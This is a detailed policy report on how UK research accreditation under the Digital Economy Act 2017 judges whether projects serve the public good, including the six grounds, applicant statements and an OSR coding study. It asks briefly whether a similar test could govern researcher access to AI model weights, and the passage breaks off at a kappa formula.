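# The public-good test for research on UK government data, and whether it could sort requests for AI model weights

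## How researchers get access to UK government data

Government departments in the United Kingdom keep records on most residents, including tax returns, benefit claims, exam results and court files. Officials collect these records to run services, but economists and social scientists can also learn things from them that no survey would show. The Digital Economy Act 2017 ("the Act") gives public authorities a legal way to share such records for research. Anything that identifies people must first be removed from the data, and the research must be accredited as being in the public interest. The UK Statistics Authority ("the Authority"), the statutory body responsible for official statistics, sets the criteria and grants the accreditation. Its Research Accreditation Panel ("the panel") oversees how the criteria are applied. The Authority's executive office, the Office for National Statistics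 (ONS), runs a secure facility where much of the research takes place.

By July 2026 the scheme had accredited more than 6,400 researchers and nearly 1,300 projects, in 12 secure facilities, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), a consultation on new criteria. The number of people at work at any one time is a good deal smaller. ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) gives about 1,900 active researchers and 800 live projects for the ONS facility, with 142 datasets on offer. (ADR UK, short for Administrative Data Research UK, is a publicly funded programme that pays for much of the work of preparing government data for research.)

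### What the Act permits

Section 64 of the UK's *Digital Economy Act 2017*, in Part 5, Chapter 5, lets a public authority disclose information it holds in connection with its functions to another person for research. Disclosing personal information, which here includes information about companies, is subject to six conditions. The most basic is de-identification, which means processing the data before disclosure so that they do not state a person's identity and nobody is reasonably likely to deduce it from the data, alone or combined with other information. Those who process the data must take reasonable steps to prevent leaks, and only they or the public authority may pass the data on. The research must be accredited, as must everyone who processes, receives or uses the data. Those who disclose or process the data must also have regard to a code of practice, which the UK Statistics Authority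 writes and both Houses of Parliament had to approve.

De-identified data are still records of individual people or firms, and the legal standard depends on how likely it is that someone could be identified. Pete Stokes, an official in charge of research support and data access, gives an invented example in slides published with Young's *Statistics and Research for the Public Good*. His de-identified table replaces each person's name with their sex and their address with a postcode, but keeps half of their number plate and their full date of birth. A neighbour could probably still identify the people in it, and it is doubtful that a real table like this would meet the Act's standard. But research data are of little use without some such detail, so it makes sense that the Act also controls who may use them.

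A disclosure under the power does not breach any duty of confidence or most other legal restrictions on sharing, but data protection law still applies in full. Health and adult social care bodies cannot use the power for information they hold in those roles. Anyone who passes on identifying information from the scheme faces up to two years in prison if they know that the Act forbids it or are reckless as to whether it does. For tax data, the prosecution need not prove knowledge or recklessness, and the accused must show that they reasonably believed the disclosure was lawful or the information was already public.

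The Act doesn't oblige departments to share data. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018) describes the power to share it as a "permissive gateway". The public authority whose data a project wants to use (the data owner) must also agree. The UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework* leaves that decision to the owner's discretion, so a project can pass the public-good test and still get no data.

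### Why people, facilities and projects need separate accreditation

Parliament's scheme accredits the researchers, the facility that handles the data and the project separately, each against its own criteria. This makes sense because any one of the three can have problems when the other two don't. For example, a careful, well-trained statistician may propose a project that benefits only a client, or a worthwhile project may be run by someone who has never learned that a table cell with one person in it can identify that person.

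The 2018 criteria for researchers cover their competence and conduct, not what they want to study. An applicant needs a degree with a significant proportion of mathematics or statistics, or at least three years of quantitative research experience. The applicant must also agree to take any training the UK Statistics Authority requires, sign a declaration and be listed on a public register. Accreditation then lasts five years by default. The draft criteria that the Authority put out for consultation in 2026 would make entry somewhat easier by accepting either a degree with relevant training in research methods or two years of applied research.

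Researchers usually call the facility a trusted research environment, and the code's term is "processor"; this report uses "processing environment". It may be accredited to prepare data (by linking, matching and de-identifying them), to store data and give researchers access, or to do both. Assessors check its staff's skills and compare its security controls with ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. It must publish its data policies and submit to audits. Under the 2026 draft, it would also have to block access from outside the UK, including by people who use a virtual private network to hide their location.

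Projects face six criteria. The research must:

- comply with UK law;
- be in the public interest;
- be transparent, in its aims and in its results;
- meet appropriate ethical standards;
- use data that suit the question and do not exceed what it needs;
- name all its researchers, each of them accredited.

Public interest is the only condition on this list that section 71 of the Act requires the Authority to set for research. An accredited researcher must still get each new project accredited, and a project's accreditation lasts five years at most. The Authority can withdraw any of the three accreditations separately, but work may continue only while all three are in force.

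### From a court database to published results

The Ministry of Justice's Data First programme is an example of how these parts work together. The Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, has run its cases on a system called Xhibit. Court staff entered the records to manage trials, not for research. One problem is that no reliable number identifies a defendant across cases, and the same person may appear under a misspelt name, an alias or an old address.

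The Ministry of Justice's guide for researchers, *Data First* (2025), describes how the ministry's analysts identify records that belong to the same person. They wrote a program, Splink, that compares records in pairs. Agreement on each detail adds to a match score, and a shared date of birth adds more than a shared gender because it is better evidence. When a pair scores above a set threshold, the analysts treat the two records as one person. Some errors remain at any threshold, because a low one merges different people's records and a high one splits a single defendant into several. The ministry then replaces names and other identifiers with a meaningless code that no working system uses, and sends the result to the processing environment. ADR UK's *Crown Court dataset becomes second output available to researchers* (2020) reports that the first Crown Court dataset reached the ONS Secure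 Research Service on 11 August 2020.

A researcher who wants to use data owned by the courts service needs personal accreditation and then two approvals for the project. The courts service decides first. The application must list every variable the researcher wants, with a reason for each, and the reviewers consider ethics, necessity, data protection and the overall benefit of the research. The project then needs accreditation under the Authority's criteria. Two bodies therefore weigh the project's benefit, and a refusal by either stops it. While they wait, applicants can write and test their code on synthetic datasets, which copy the structure of the real ones but contain no real cases. The Ministry of Justice offers these on its *Data First* page.

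Once both approvals are in place, ONS opens a project space and puts the requested datasets in it. The researcher works there from a secure room or through an organisation with a certified connection, using ordinary statistical software. The researcher cannot download the data. To take out a table or chart, the researcher has to request it, and staff release it only after checking that nobody could be identified from it.

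Kitty Lymperopoulou of the University of Plymouth used the Crown Court and magistrates' court data in this way to study whether courts treat ethnic groups differently. *Ethnic inequalities in the criminal justice system* (Lymperopoulou, 2025) reports that, after adjusting for factors such as the type and severity of the offence and previous convictions, the odds of imprisonment were 41% higher for Chinese defendants than for white British ones, and 16% to 21% higher for defendants from Asian groups. Gaps in sentence length mostly shrank or vanished after similar adjustments, though Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Black Caribbean defendants still received sentences 4% to 11% longer. Lymperopoulou interprets the remaining gaps as a sign of biased treatment, which is reasonable, but court databases do not record everything a judge considered. The full analysis is in *Ethnic inequalities in sentencing*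 (Lymperopoulou, 2024), published in the *British Journal of Criminology*.

The defendants' records stayed in the processing environment, and only group-level estimates like these left it. The ministry did not have to endorse the conclusions, which reflected poorly on the courts, but it acted on them. In 2024 it published its own justice statistics for the separate ethnic subgroups for the first time, and cited the research.

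### The Five Safes

People who run processing environments usually explain these controls with a framework called the Five Safes. Safe people are trained and accredited researchers. Safe data are de-identified. Safe settings are the secure facilities, and safe outputs are results that staff have checked before release. These four are all ways of keeping confidential information from getting out. The fifth, safe projects, concerns the purpose of the research. In Stokes's slides, a safe project is one that is legal and feasible and serves the public good. The public-good test belongs to this fifth part of the framework. The other four would work just as well without it, because a project with no public value could still meet their requirements.

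### The older route, and how the two came together

Researchers could already get access to some government data before the 2017 Act. Section 39 of the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* makes it a crime to disclose personal information that the Authority holds, with exceptions that include disclosure to an "approved researcher", meaning an individual to whom the Authority has granted access for statistical research. This exception, known as the Approved Researcher gateway, covers only data that the Authority itself holds, which in practice means ONS data, whereas the 2017 power extends to public authorities generally. The Authority approves individuals and must consider whether each is "fit and proper" and what the access is for, but section 39 does not require the research to be in the public interest.

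ONS nevertheless ran the older gateway with a list of acceptable public-good purposes, and the UK Statistics Authority adopted that list when it drew up the criteria for the new Act.

The Act became law on 27 April 2017, and the research power came into force in April and May 2018. Parliament approved the code and criteria that July. The Authority's published list of projects accredited under the Act begins in October 2019. For the next two years, the Act and the older Approved Researcher gateway ran side by side under separate oversight, until the panel agreed to oversee both. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 9 September 2021* (2021), members wanted common standards for both routes. They also wanted the 2017 Act to remain the default for ONS data, with the older gateway kept for the limited cases where exemptions in the Act prevent its use.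 The panel's current terms of reference, in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026), confirm that projects on either route have had to meet the same criteria since 9 September 2021.

In 2025 the Authority used a survey and focus groups to review the criteria, which were by then more than five years old. It published a revised draft on 31 July 2026 and took comments until 23 October.

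### The question about AI models

The company that trains an AI model (the developer) controls access to the model's weights, much as a government department controls its data, and must decide which outside researchers' requests to grant. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Some researchers want weights for interpretability research, which examines a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Others want them for evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Both can serve AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The UK has years of experience judging research projects by their public good. Could a comparable test identify which AI safety, interpretability and evaluation projects should get access to model weights?

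## What the law counts as public interest

The Act does not define the "public interest" that accredited research must serve. In its criteria, the Authority uses the term to mean the same as "public good" in an older law, the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, which set up the Authority.

Section 7 of that law gives the Authority the objective of promoting and safeguarding official statistics that "serve the public good". Under the section, this "includes in particular" keeping people informed about society and the economy, and helping to develop and evaluate public policy. Parliament wrote this for official figures such as the unemployment rate, not for outsiders' research projects. The words "includes in particular" also allow other things to count, so applicants need the Authority's own list to tell whether, say, checking another researcher's results would qualify.

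### The six grounds

Under the criteria of the UK Statistics Authority, the primary purpose of a project must be to serve the public interest in one or more of six ways. It is easy to imagine a project that would meet each of them:

1. Provide an evidence base for public policy decisions. An economist could link school and tax records to find out whether a grant for teenagers from poor families raised their later earnings, so that ministers can decide whether to keep it.
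2. Provide an evidence base for delivering public services. An analyst could use past court records to estimate how long different kinds of trial take, so that the courts service can schedule its judges better.
3. Provide an evidence base for decisions that are likely to bring significant benefits to the economy, society or people's quality of life. A team could use employment records to find out which regions are short of electricians, so that employers and charities can decide where to run training courses.
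4. Replicate, validate, challenge or review other research, including official statistics. A researcher could rerun a published study of the minimum wage on the same records to see whether its result holds.
5. Significantly extend understanding of social or economic trends or events. A sociologist could trace how closely people's earnings follow those of their parents, and whether the link has weakened over the generations.
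6. Improve existing research or official statistics in quality, coverage or presentation. A statistician could compare tax records with a household survey to find out which self-employed people the survey misses, and then correct its earnings figures.

Many projects would fit more than one of these. Lymperopoulou's research on sentencing, for example, extended understanding of the courts and gave the Ministry of Justice evidence to act on.

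The first half of the list is about evidence for decisions, and the second half is about knowledge. Only the ground on beneficial decisions specifies who must benefit: people in the UK, UK nationals, and people born in the UK who now live abroad. The grounds on policy and public services are presumably meant for the UK too, but their wording does not limit them to it. The grounds on knowledge don't require a benefit to anyone in particular. A study that confirms an existing result qualifies even if no decision depends on it.

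Some grounds are also harder to meet than others. The word "significantly" appears in two of them, those on beneficial decisions and on social and economic understanding. It does not appear in the ground on evidence for policy, so evidence for a minor policy decision can qualify. A project needs to meet only one ground, so one with modest aims can rely on the easiest. Applicants do seem to favour policy. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), the Authority's regulatory arm, reported in *Statistics that serve the public good* that they mainly think of public good as evidence for policy makers.

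### What "primary purpose" means

The criteria do not define "primary purpose", but it most naturally means the main thing a project is for, as opposed to the researcher's personal motives or the project's side effects. A student may also want a doctorate, or a consultant a fee, but a public benefit that is only a by-product isn't enough. Suppose a supermarket chain wants local earnings data to choose sites for new shops. Its analysis might teach the public something about local economies, but the project would not meet the criterion because its main purpose would still be to choose sites. If a council ran the same analysis on the same data to decide which high streets need help, the project would meet the criterion.

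When a House of Commons committee considered the draft code and criteria on 28 June 2018, Mike Gapes MP asked whether companies would gain commercially from public data, and whether the public sector would share in the gains (Hansard, *Draft Research Code of Practice and Draft Accreditation Criteria*, 2018). The minister, Margot James, replied that use of the data might in time produce a commercial return, "but it would have to be for the public good". She cited the AI company DeepMind's work with Moorfields Eye Hospital to improve diagnosis. This was an odd example, because the research power does not cover data that health bodies hold for health services. But her answer fits the criteria, which exclude projects that are mainly for profit and allow those where profit is secondary. Neither James's remarks nor the criteria make clear how to classify a project with equally important public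 and private purposes.

The criterion is also about aims, so a well-designed study that finds nothing useful still meets it. The Authority can later withdraw accreditation from a project that is no longer in the public interest.

### The whole test as a formula

Public interest is one of six conditions for projects. Together they have a simple logical form:

> **Project qualifies = lawful AND (G1 OR G2 OR G3 OR G4 OR G5 OR G6) AND transparent AND ethical AND data necessary and proportionate AND researchers named and accredited**

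G1 to G6 are the six grounds, and each is true if it describes the project's primary purpose. ("Necessary and proportionate" is the wording of the 2026 draft. The 2018 criteria ask for data that are suitable and do not exceed what the project requires.)

An applicant needs to meet only one of the grounds, because they are joined by "or", and gains nothing by meeting all of them. The conditions are joined by "and", so strength on one cannot make up for failure on another. A study that could save the government billions still fails if it asks for full dates of birth when ages would be enough.

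Apart from the two uses of "significantly", the public-interest condition does not measure the size of the benefit. A project either meets the condition or doesn't, so reviewers cannot use it to rank two worthwhile projects. This gap does little harm for government data, because one team's use of a dataset does not use it up, but it would be a bigger problem for anything that only a few projects could have.

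The formula also makes the test look more mechanical than it is. Each term requires judgement, and the Authority's 2018 criteria state that it decides case by case, depending on the content of the proposal. Under section 71 the Authority "may" accredit research, so a project must satisfy the formula but is not entitled to accreditation if it does.

### Where harm comes in

None of the six grounds mentions harm. A study of which neighbourhoods produce the most convicted burglars, intended as evidence for policing policy, might well lead newspapers to stigmatise residents. It would still meet the public-interest condition because it would provide an evidence base for public policy.

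Reviewers have to deal with the stigma under the ethics condition. The 2018 criteria require ethical standards that suit the nature and intended use of the personal information. The Authority may ask for evidence that the applicant has considered ethical issues and, if anyone has raised concerns, has included in the proposal a strategy for reducing their impact. The evidence may cover consent, confidentiality, the risks of new technologies, human oversight of the methods, and the views of the public.

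Reviewers ask separately whether the project has a public purpose and whether the applicant has dealt with the ethical problems properly. The criteria don't tell them to weigh harm against benefit, which would let a very valuable project justify more harm than a trivial one. Reviewers might still do this informally when they decide what counts as an "appropriate" strategy.

The code of practice does make one explicit comparison of burdens and benefits, in its principle of proportionality. The burdens and costs of disclosing data, whoever bears them, must be proportionate to the anticipated benefits of the research. "Burdens" could be read to include harm to the people in the data. But the rest of the principle is about cheaper alternatives, efficient supply and fees, so the word more likely means the work of providing the data.

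### What the wording shuts out and what it leaves open

The law most clearly excludes research with a mainly private purpose, such as the supermarket's. The grounds also favour the social sciences, because new understanding counts in its own right only if it concerns "social or economic trends or events". A computer scientist who wanted tax records only to develop a faster algorithm would have to argue that the work would improve existing research or inform some decision. Teaching is not on the list, so a lecturer could not use the real records just to give students practice.

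It is less clear what happens to researchers who don't yet know whether a dataset can answer their question. In the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025), panel members took low demand as a sign that these exploratory projects didn't need a special arrangement, but they were unsure whether some might be left without a way to get data.

The official texts differ on whether the list is complete. The criteria require one or more "of the following" ways, which suggests that it is. The code of practice introduces the same six grounds with "for example", and the UK Statistics Authority's ethics guidance, *Considering Public Good in Research and Statistics*, uses "broadly includes". The criteria probably decide the matter in practice, since they set the conditions for accreditation, but an applicant with a good purpose that is not on the list could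 cite the other two texts.

The grounds also do not require anyone to judge whether a policy is good. Research that helps a government cut a benefit and research that helps it raise the same benefit both provide evidence for policy. The Office for Statistics Regulation defends a similar neutrality about official statistics. In *How do we currently think official statistics can serve the public good?*, it describes its role as supporting confidence in statistics and their appropriate use, and leaves others to decide what is good or bad for the public.

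The public-interest condition does not require officials to judge the merits of policies when they accredit research. This is an advantage because officials who judged them could block research that embarrassed the government, but it also means the condition cannot stop research that would mainly serve a harmful policy.

### How the Authority arrived at this wording

In the draft that the UK Statistics Authority published in September 2017, the criteria already contained the six grounds, but the code of practice had a different, stricter list of four. There, replicating a study counted only if it led to improvements in existing research, so a replication that merely confirmed the original result might not have qualified.

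Several respondents noticed the mismatch. The government's reply to the consultation, the Cabinet Office's *Digital Economy Act, Part 5* (2018), explains that the final text uses the Approved Researcher definition in both places, and that the older scheme had gone through a public consultation in 2015. With this change, replication counts as being in the public interest whatever its result, though the code still includes the words "for example".

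The consultation received only 38 formal responses, twelve of which dealt with the research code and criteria. Nine of those twelve respondents found the code and criteria clear, but ten of the eleven who answered a further question thought something was missing or needed more detail.

The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians, was among the critics. Its *Response to government consultation on Digital Economy Act 2017* concentrated on the wording around the six grounds and left the grounds themselves alone. The Society asked what the "highest ethical standards" in the draft code were, and suggested a reference to accepted standards. It asked why the Authority "may choose" to publish details of applications and their outcomes, instead of having to. It also objected to the exclusion of health and adult social care data, which it considered a particular limitation,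 and warned that researchers might have to go through duplicate procedures to get data from different sources.

The government accepted the point about ethics. Under the final code, ethical standards should be "appropriate to the nature of the research", with the principles of the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee given as an example. This wording is clearer than "highest" but arguably less demanding. The government kept the words "may also choose to publish". It also kept the health exclusion, which is in the Act itself, and the Cabinet Office replied only that a footnote made the exclusion clear.

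### What members of the public mean by "public good"

Nobody had asked the public in any depth what it understood by the term until ADR UK and OSR ran workshops in 2022. *Public perceptions of public good* (Harkness, Rijneveld and colleagues, 2022) describes the results. In June 2022, 68 people took part in five one-day workshops, in London, Cardiff, Glasgow, Belfast and online. Local recruiters looked for a wide range of people, but excluded anyone who worked with or studied data or statistics. Participants received £150 each. They first discussed their own ideas of public good, then heard short presentations from ADR UK and OSR, and then discussed invented examples of data use in small groups. Ten returned for an online session in July to check the researchers' interpretation and discuss open questions.

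Harkness and colleagues grouped the results under five themes:

- Members of the public should help to decide whether a use of data serves the public good.
- Research should address real needs, including those of small groups and future generations.
- Organisations should tell the public clearly how they use data and what comes of it.
- Research should minimise harm.
- Everyone who handles public data should apply strong safeguards such as the Five Safes.

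The participants' views were close to the official criteria on several points. They accepted research that only improves understanding, or that checks established evidence, and some said they didn't want to get in the way of science. But they disagreed about who "the public" is. Some thought research should meet the needs of as many people as possible, while others wanted to put those in greatest need first, however few they were. The smaller follow-up group agreed that need mattered more than numbers. The six grounds do not cover this question.

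Participants also took the official terms to mean different things. "Public good" suggested something wholly good. "Public interest" often suggested something the public finds interesting, which might not be good, and "public benefit" suggested something tangible that might not help the wider public. The Authority's decision to treat the first two as equivalent makes legal sense, but it could mislead people who read that a project is "in the public interest".

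The biggest difference was over harm. Participants saw avoiding harm as part of the meaning of public good, and seemed to worry more about stereotyping and discrimination than about data breaches. They felt that research that widened inequality would not serve the public good, even if it benefited some people. They wanted decision-makers to anticipate harm before granting access, perhaps by consulting the groups concerned, and wondered whether the answers could inform the public-good test itself. The imagined study of burglars would probably fail such a test, although it meets the current public-interest condition.

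These findings can't show how many people in the UK hold such views, because the sample was small and not representative. Officials from ADR UK and OSR also stayed throughout the London workshop, which may have discouraged criticism, though they left the later workshops after their presentations. The workshops are better evidence that thoughtful people with no background in the subject find the official definition incomplete. *Walking the walk* (Kashef, 2025), an update on ADR UK's public engagement work, reports that ADR UK has since tried to act on the results.

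### The 2026 draft

The criteria that the UK Statistics Authority put out for consultation in July 2026 keep all six grounds word for word. Most of the changes for projects are in the other conditions:

| Condition | 2018 criteria | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Comply with all UK law; show that researchers will follow data protection principles | Comply with all UK law, including the Act, data protection legislation and the Human Rights Act 1998 |
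| Public interest | At least one of six grounds as primary purpose | The same |
| Transparent | Publish all results when the project is complete; commit to discussing useful findings with the main stakeholders | Publish outcomes within a reasonable time; explain how stakeholders will hear of them; delays or omissions possible in exceptional circumstances |
| Ethical | Meet appropriate standards; supply evidence if the Authority asks for it | Meet appropriate standards; every proposal must discuss ethical issues and include a strategy for limiting the adverse impacts it anticipates |
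| Data | Suitable, and no more than the project requires | Suitable, and necessary and proportionate to what the project requires |
| Researchers | All named, and accredited before they get access | The same |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Include a data breach reported to the Information Commissioner's Office | Include any data breach relating to the project, and the loss of accreditation by all its researchers |

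The ethics clause would change most. Under the 2018 text, an applicant needs a strategy only if someone has raised concerns. The draft would require every applicant to consider adverse impacts in advance, which is close to what the workshop participants wanted. It would also drop the list of example evidence, which includes considering the public's views. Reviewers still would not have to compare the adverse impacts with the benefits. The data clause doesn't require this either, because "proportionate" there refers to the project's needs, not its value.

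A new exception to the transparency clause would let researchers leave out details if publishing them would jeopardise the research's contribution to the public interest. The Authority would publish the reason on a public register. The draft thus allows for cases where openness works against the public interest, which the 2018 criteria for projects do not.

Another new clause would require processing environments to assess the ethical and public-interest risks of the datasets they accept, consider whether the processing fits public expectations, and report serious concerns to the data owner or the Authority. This would explicitly add public-interest risks to the criteria, but as a duty on the environments rather than as part of the test for projects.

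The procedures for changing the criteria and the code of practice may partly explain why the six grounds were left unchanged. Under the Act, the Authority can revise the criteria without a vote in Parliament, after consulting ministers, the Information Commissioner, the tax authority and the devolved governments. But a revised code has to go before Parliament, and either House can block it within 40 days. The code repeats the six grounds, so changing them only in the criteria would recreate the mismatch that respondents complained about in 2017.

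The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 22 September 2025* (2025) record a plan to hold the formal consultation towards the end of that year, so it started more than six months late. The Royal Statistical Society's *Upcoming policy consultations* still listed the consultation in late November 2026. It gave the closing date as 31 December 2027 instead of 23 October 2026, which is either a mistake or an extension that the Authority's own page does not show. The Authority does not appear to have published an outcome by early December 2026, and the 2018 wording applies until it adopts new criteria.

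## How applicants show that a project serves the public good

Before a project has produced any results, reviewers have to decide whether it will serve the public good. Their main evidence is what the applicant writes on the application form.

### The application form

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Defining the Public Good in Applications to Access Public Data* (2021) describes the form that applicants used in 2019 and 2020. Applicants had to demonstrate that their project "will deliver a clear public good to the UK". The form had seven free-text boxes, each for one kind of benefit, and applicants had to fill in at least one. The boxes matched the six grounds in the criteria, except that the ground covering checks on official statistics and other research was split into two boxes.

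This instruction is stricter than the criteria, which concern a project's primary purpose. Applicants can truthfully describe a project's purpose before it starts, but they can't demonstrate that it will deliver a benefit, because the study might find nothing or ministers might ignore it. They can only give good reasons to expect a benefit. The criteria that the UK Statistics Authority proposed in 2026 are more realistic, since they would have applicants set out the "anticipated impact" of the research.

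Other answers on the form also help show whether a project serves the public good. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Project Accreditation Application Guidance* (2021) required applicants to write a 100-word abstract for publication, up to 500 words on the project's purpose and up to 1,000 on its methods. They also had to explain why published data would not be enough and name any outside organisation that had commissioned the work. A separate question covered risks to the public good, other adverse effects, and how the applicant would address them. The Authority warned that it was unlikely to find a public good in research whose findings stayed private.

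Methods matter because a project can't deliver its benefit if its analysis can't answer the question. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Project Accreditation Example Application* (2022) reproduces an answer from a team that wanted to study why Covid-19 killed more people in minority ethnic groups. The team planned to fit Cox models to census and hospital records already linked to Covid-19 deaths. These models estimate how much higher the death rate is in one group than in another after allowing for other differences. If deprivation or crowded households explained the gap, the government would know whom to prioritise for vaccination, and roughly how far a policy against deprivation would narrow ethnic inequalities. The answer is convincing because it connects each step of the analysis to a decision someone could make.

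The form has since changed. Researchers who needed data from several parts of the UK used to answer nearly the same questions on several different forms, as Coulson (2025) explains in an article for Research Data Scotland, which helps researchers get access to Scottish public-sector data. A group led by ADR UK compared the forms and recommended common wording, fewer forms, and ethics questions inside the main form instead of a separate self-assessment. Research Data Scotland launched its version on 30 October 2025 (Research Data Scotland, 2025).

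When the panel reviewed the new form that September, members wanted to limit the number of annexes. According to the UK Statistics Authority's minutes, they also asked officials to monitor word counts during the pilot so that researchers would not feel they had to fill the space. By December, according to the Authority, the pilot was due to end in March 2026. The Authority does not appear to have published an evaluation by early December 2026.

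Scottish applicants choose one or more of 13 areas of public good from a menu and then answer a single question about how the project will deliver public good, instead of filling in a box for each ground. Research Data Scotland's *Research for public good* advises them to give one or two well-evidenced examples rather than select many areas, and allows them to reuse text from funding applications. The menu includes exploratory research, which is not one of the Authority's six grounds.

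### What a good statement covers

The UK Statistics Authority's ethics guidance, *Considering Public Good in Research and Statistics*, lists four things that applicants should cover. It illustrates them with an invented study of drug treatment for people who test positive after arrest:

- Type of impact is the way in which the project helps the public, such as informing a policy or checking earlier research. The drug study would find out how well treatment services work, so that the people who run them can improve them.
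- Scale of impact is the likely size of the benefit. The applicants would give the number of offenders whom officials referred to the services over a set period.
- Population coverage means who benefits. The invented applicants admit that these offenders are a fairly small group, but add that lower drug use and less reoffending could have wider benefits.
- Impact strategy is what the team will do to get the research noticed and used. The team would meet the organisations responsible for policy and services every quarter, publish articles and short summaries, and hold a consultation event at the end.

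The guidance sets no minimum for any of these. The second and third give reviewers a rough idea of how much good a project might do, but a project with a small benefit to few people can still meet the criteria. The fourth is perhaps the most useful, since evidence for a policy does little good if nobody who works on the policy reads it.

The UK Statistics Authority published this guidance in July 2021 as what it calls "an open early draft", and later added the four points to its model application. In the older model, *Research Project Accreditation Example Application* (2021), the Authority told applicants to explain how their outputs would inform policy and decision-making. In the 2022 version, it dropped this instruction and made clear that one type of impact is enough. However, in both versions it tells applicants to refer to specific policies or decisions, which is awkward for those whose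 projects only check an earlier result.

Asking for specifics makes sense when a project's aims are broad. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 15 May 2025* (2025) record that the panel agreed it would be difficult to accredit broad projects unless researchers gave more information on the form.

In its ethics guidance, the UK Statistics Authority encourages applicants to weigh benefits against harms, which is not part of the criteria. It advises them to describe the benefits in enough detail to "fully justify any potential risks". Research Data Scotland goes further and defines public good as a net good, so the risks must not outweigh the benefits.

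### A worked example: zero-hours contracts

One of the real statements in the ethics guidance comes from a project on zero-hours contracts, under which an employer does not guarantee any hours of work. It has nine sentences, and most of them clearly answer one of the six grounds:

| Sentence | What the applicants wrote, in brief | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The research aims to improve understanding of how common the contracts are, what they are like and how they affect workers. | Understanding |
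| 2 | Many people are calling for the government to intervene, and it is likely to do so in the medium term. | Policy |
| 3 | Any intervention needs a better understanding of the contracts if it is to be evidence-based. | Policy |
| 4 | The project will contribute to this. | Policy |
| 5–6 | The project will also examine whether a higher minimum wage leads firms to use more of these contracts. | Policy and understanding |
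| 7 | Public bodies use the contracts, and so do firms that councils pay to provide services such as social care. | Public services |
| 8 | Knowing how this use responds to budgets and politics can help councils anticipate what service providers will do. | Public services |
| 9 | If the contracts affect workers' wellbeing, they may affect public services too. | Public services |

The second sentence supports the case most. It cites the recommendations of the Taylor review, a 2017 report to the government on working practices, so a reviewer can check that a decision really was expected. The first sentence is weaker than it looks, because the ground on understanding requires research to extend understanding "significantly" and the applicants promise only to improve it. This doesn't affect the outcome, because the policy ground is enough on its own.

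The statement doesn't fully cover the four points in the guidance. The type of impact is clear, and it is fairly clear who would benefit. But the applicants don't estimate how many people work under these contracts or name a ministry or council they will approach with the results. They may have covered publication elsewhere on the form, and they probably wrote the statement before the guidance existed. Still, the Authority presents it as a good example, which suggests a statement doesn't have to cover all four points.

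### What applicants claimed in 2019 and 2020

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) analysed what researchers had written in applications to find out how they think about the public good. It drew on the 90 applications made to the panel between October 2019 and July 2020, and the 50 made between January 2016 and February 2020 to the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee, which gives ethical advice on uses of public data. OSR sorted the applications by topic and type of applicant, then sampled each category, at random as far as possible, to select 12 panel applications and 18 committee applications.

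For the panel applications, OSR simply counted which of the seven boxes applicants had filled in. The committee's form had one large box for public good, so a researcher read each answer and decided which of the same seven benefits it mentioned. The counts were as follows, first by reviewing body and then by type of applicant:

| Benefit claimed | Panel (12) | Committee (18) | Academics (8) | Government (11) | Other organisations (11) |
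|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for policy | 12 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Evidence for public services | 5 | 14 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Evidence for decisions that benefit society | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Replicating, validating or challenging official statistics | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Replicating, validating or challenging existing research | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Improving existing statistics | 1 | 15 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
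| Extending understanding | 3 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

(The row for public services adds up to 19 by reviewing body but 18 by type of applicant, because of an inconsistency in the original tables.)

All 12 panel applicants claimed that their work would inform policy, and ten claimed that it would support decisions of significant benefit to society. Only one offered to replicate, validate or challenge official statistics. OSR speculates that researchers may not want to say openly that they will challenge official figures, in case reviewers disapprove. This is plausible because the applicants were asking for access to official data. But perhaps few researchers planned such work, and the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

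The sample is small but large enough to support the result on policy. All 12 sampled applications claimed policy relevance. If fewer than about 80% of the 90 panel applications had done so, the chance of this happening in a random sample would have been less than 5%. The result on official statistics is much less certain, because one in 12 applications is compatible with a true share of up to about a third.

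The biggest difference between the two groups is in improving statistics, which 83% of committee applicants and 8% of panel applicants mentioned. OSR attributes this to the two bodies attracting different people. Academics usually have an ethics board at their own university, so most applicants to the committee come from government or other organisations, and improving statistics may matter more to government staff. But the difference also appears among organisations outside government and universities, where five of seven committee applicants mentioned improving statistics and none of the four panel applicants did. The forms probably explain part of this, because a passing remark in the committee's large box could count as a mention, whereas a panel applicant had to decide to fill in a separate box.

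Claims also varied by topic. All eight applications on population mentioned policy, as did six of the seven on business and five of the six on children. Only three of the seven on health mentioned policy, while five mentioned public services and five mentioned benefits to society. Most of this contrast comes from applications to the committee, because both health applications to the panel claimed policy relevance. The panel sample contained no environmental projects.

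OSR then read the statements for benefits that the seven boxes do not list. Fourteen of the 30 applications mentioned costs, value for money or public spending. Six offered better information about particular regions, and some presented linking datasets or working with other researchers as a benefit in itself. Seven of the committee applications had at least one paragraph of background with no clear connection to any benefit, even though the form set no minimum length. Word limits alone may therefore not prevent the padding that worried the panel in 2025.

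### How reliable the coding was

A second researcher independently coded four of the committee applications to check whether another reader would find the same benefits in them. Each coder made 28 yes-or-no judgements, one for each of seven benefits in each application, and the two agreed on 21 of them (75%). OSR calls this "substantial" agreement, citing Landis and Koch's 1977 guidance.

This is a mistake, because Landis and Koch devised their bands for a statistic called kappa, not for percentages. Two people who answered at random would still agree some of the time, and kappa corrects for this:

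> **κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)**

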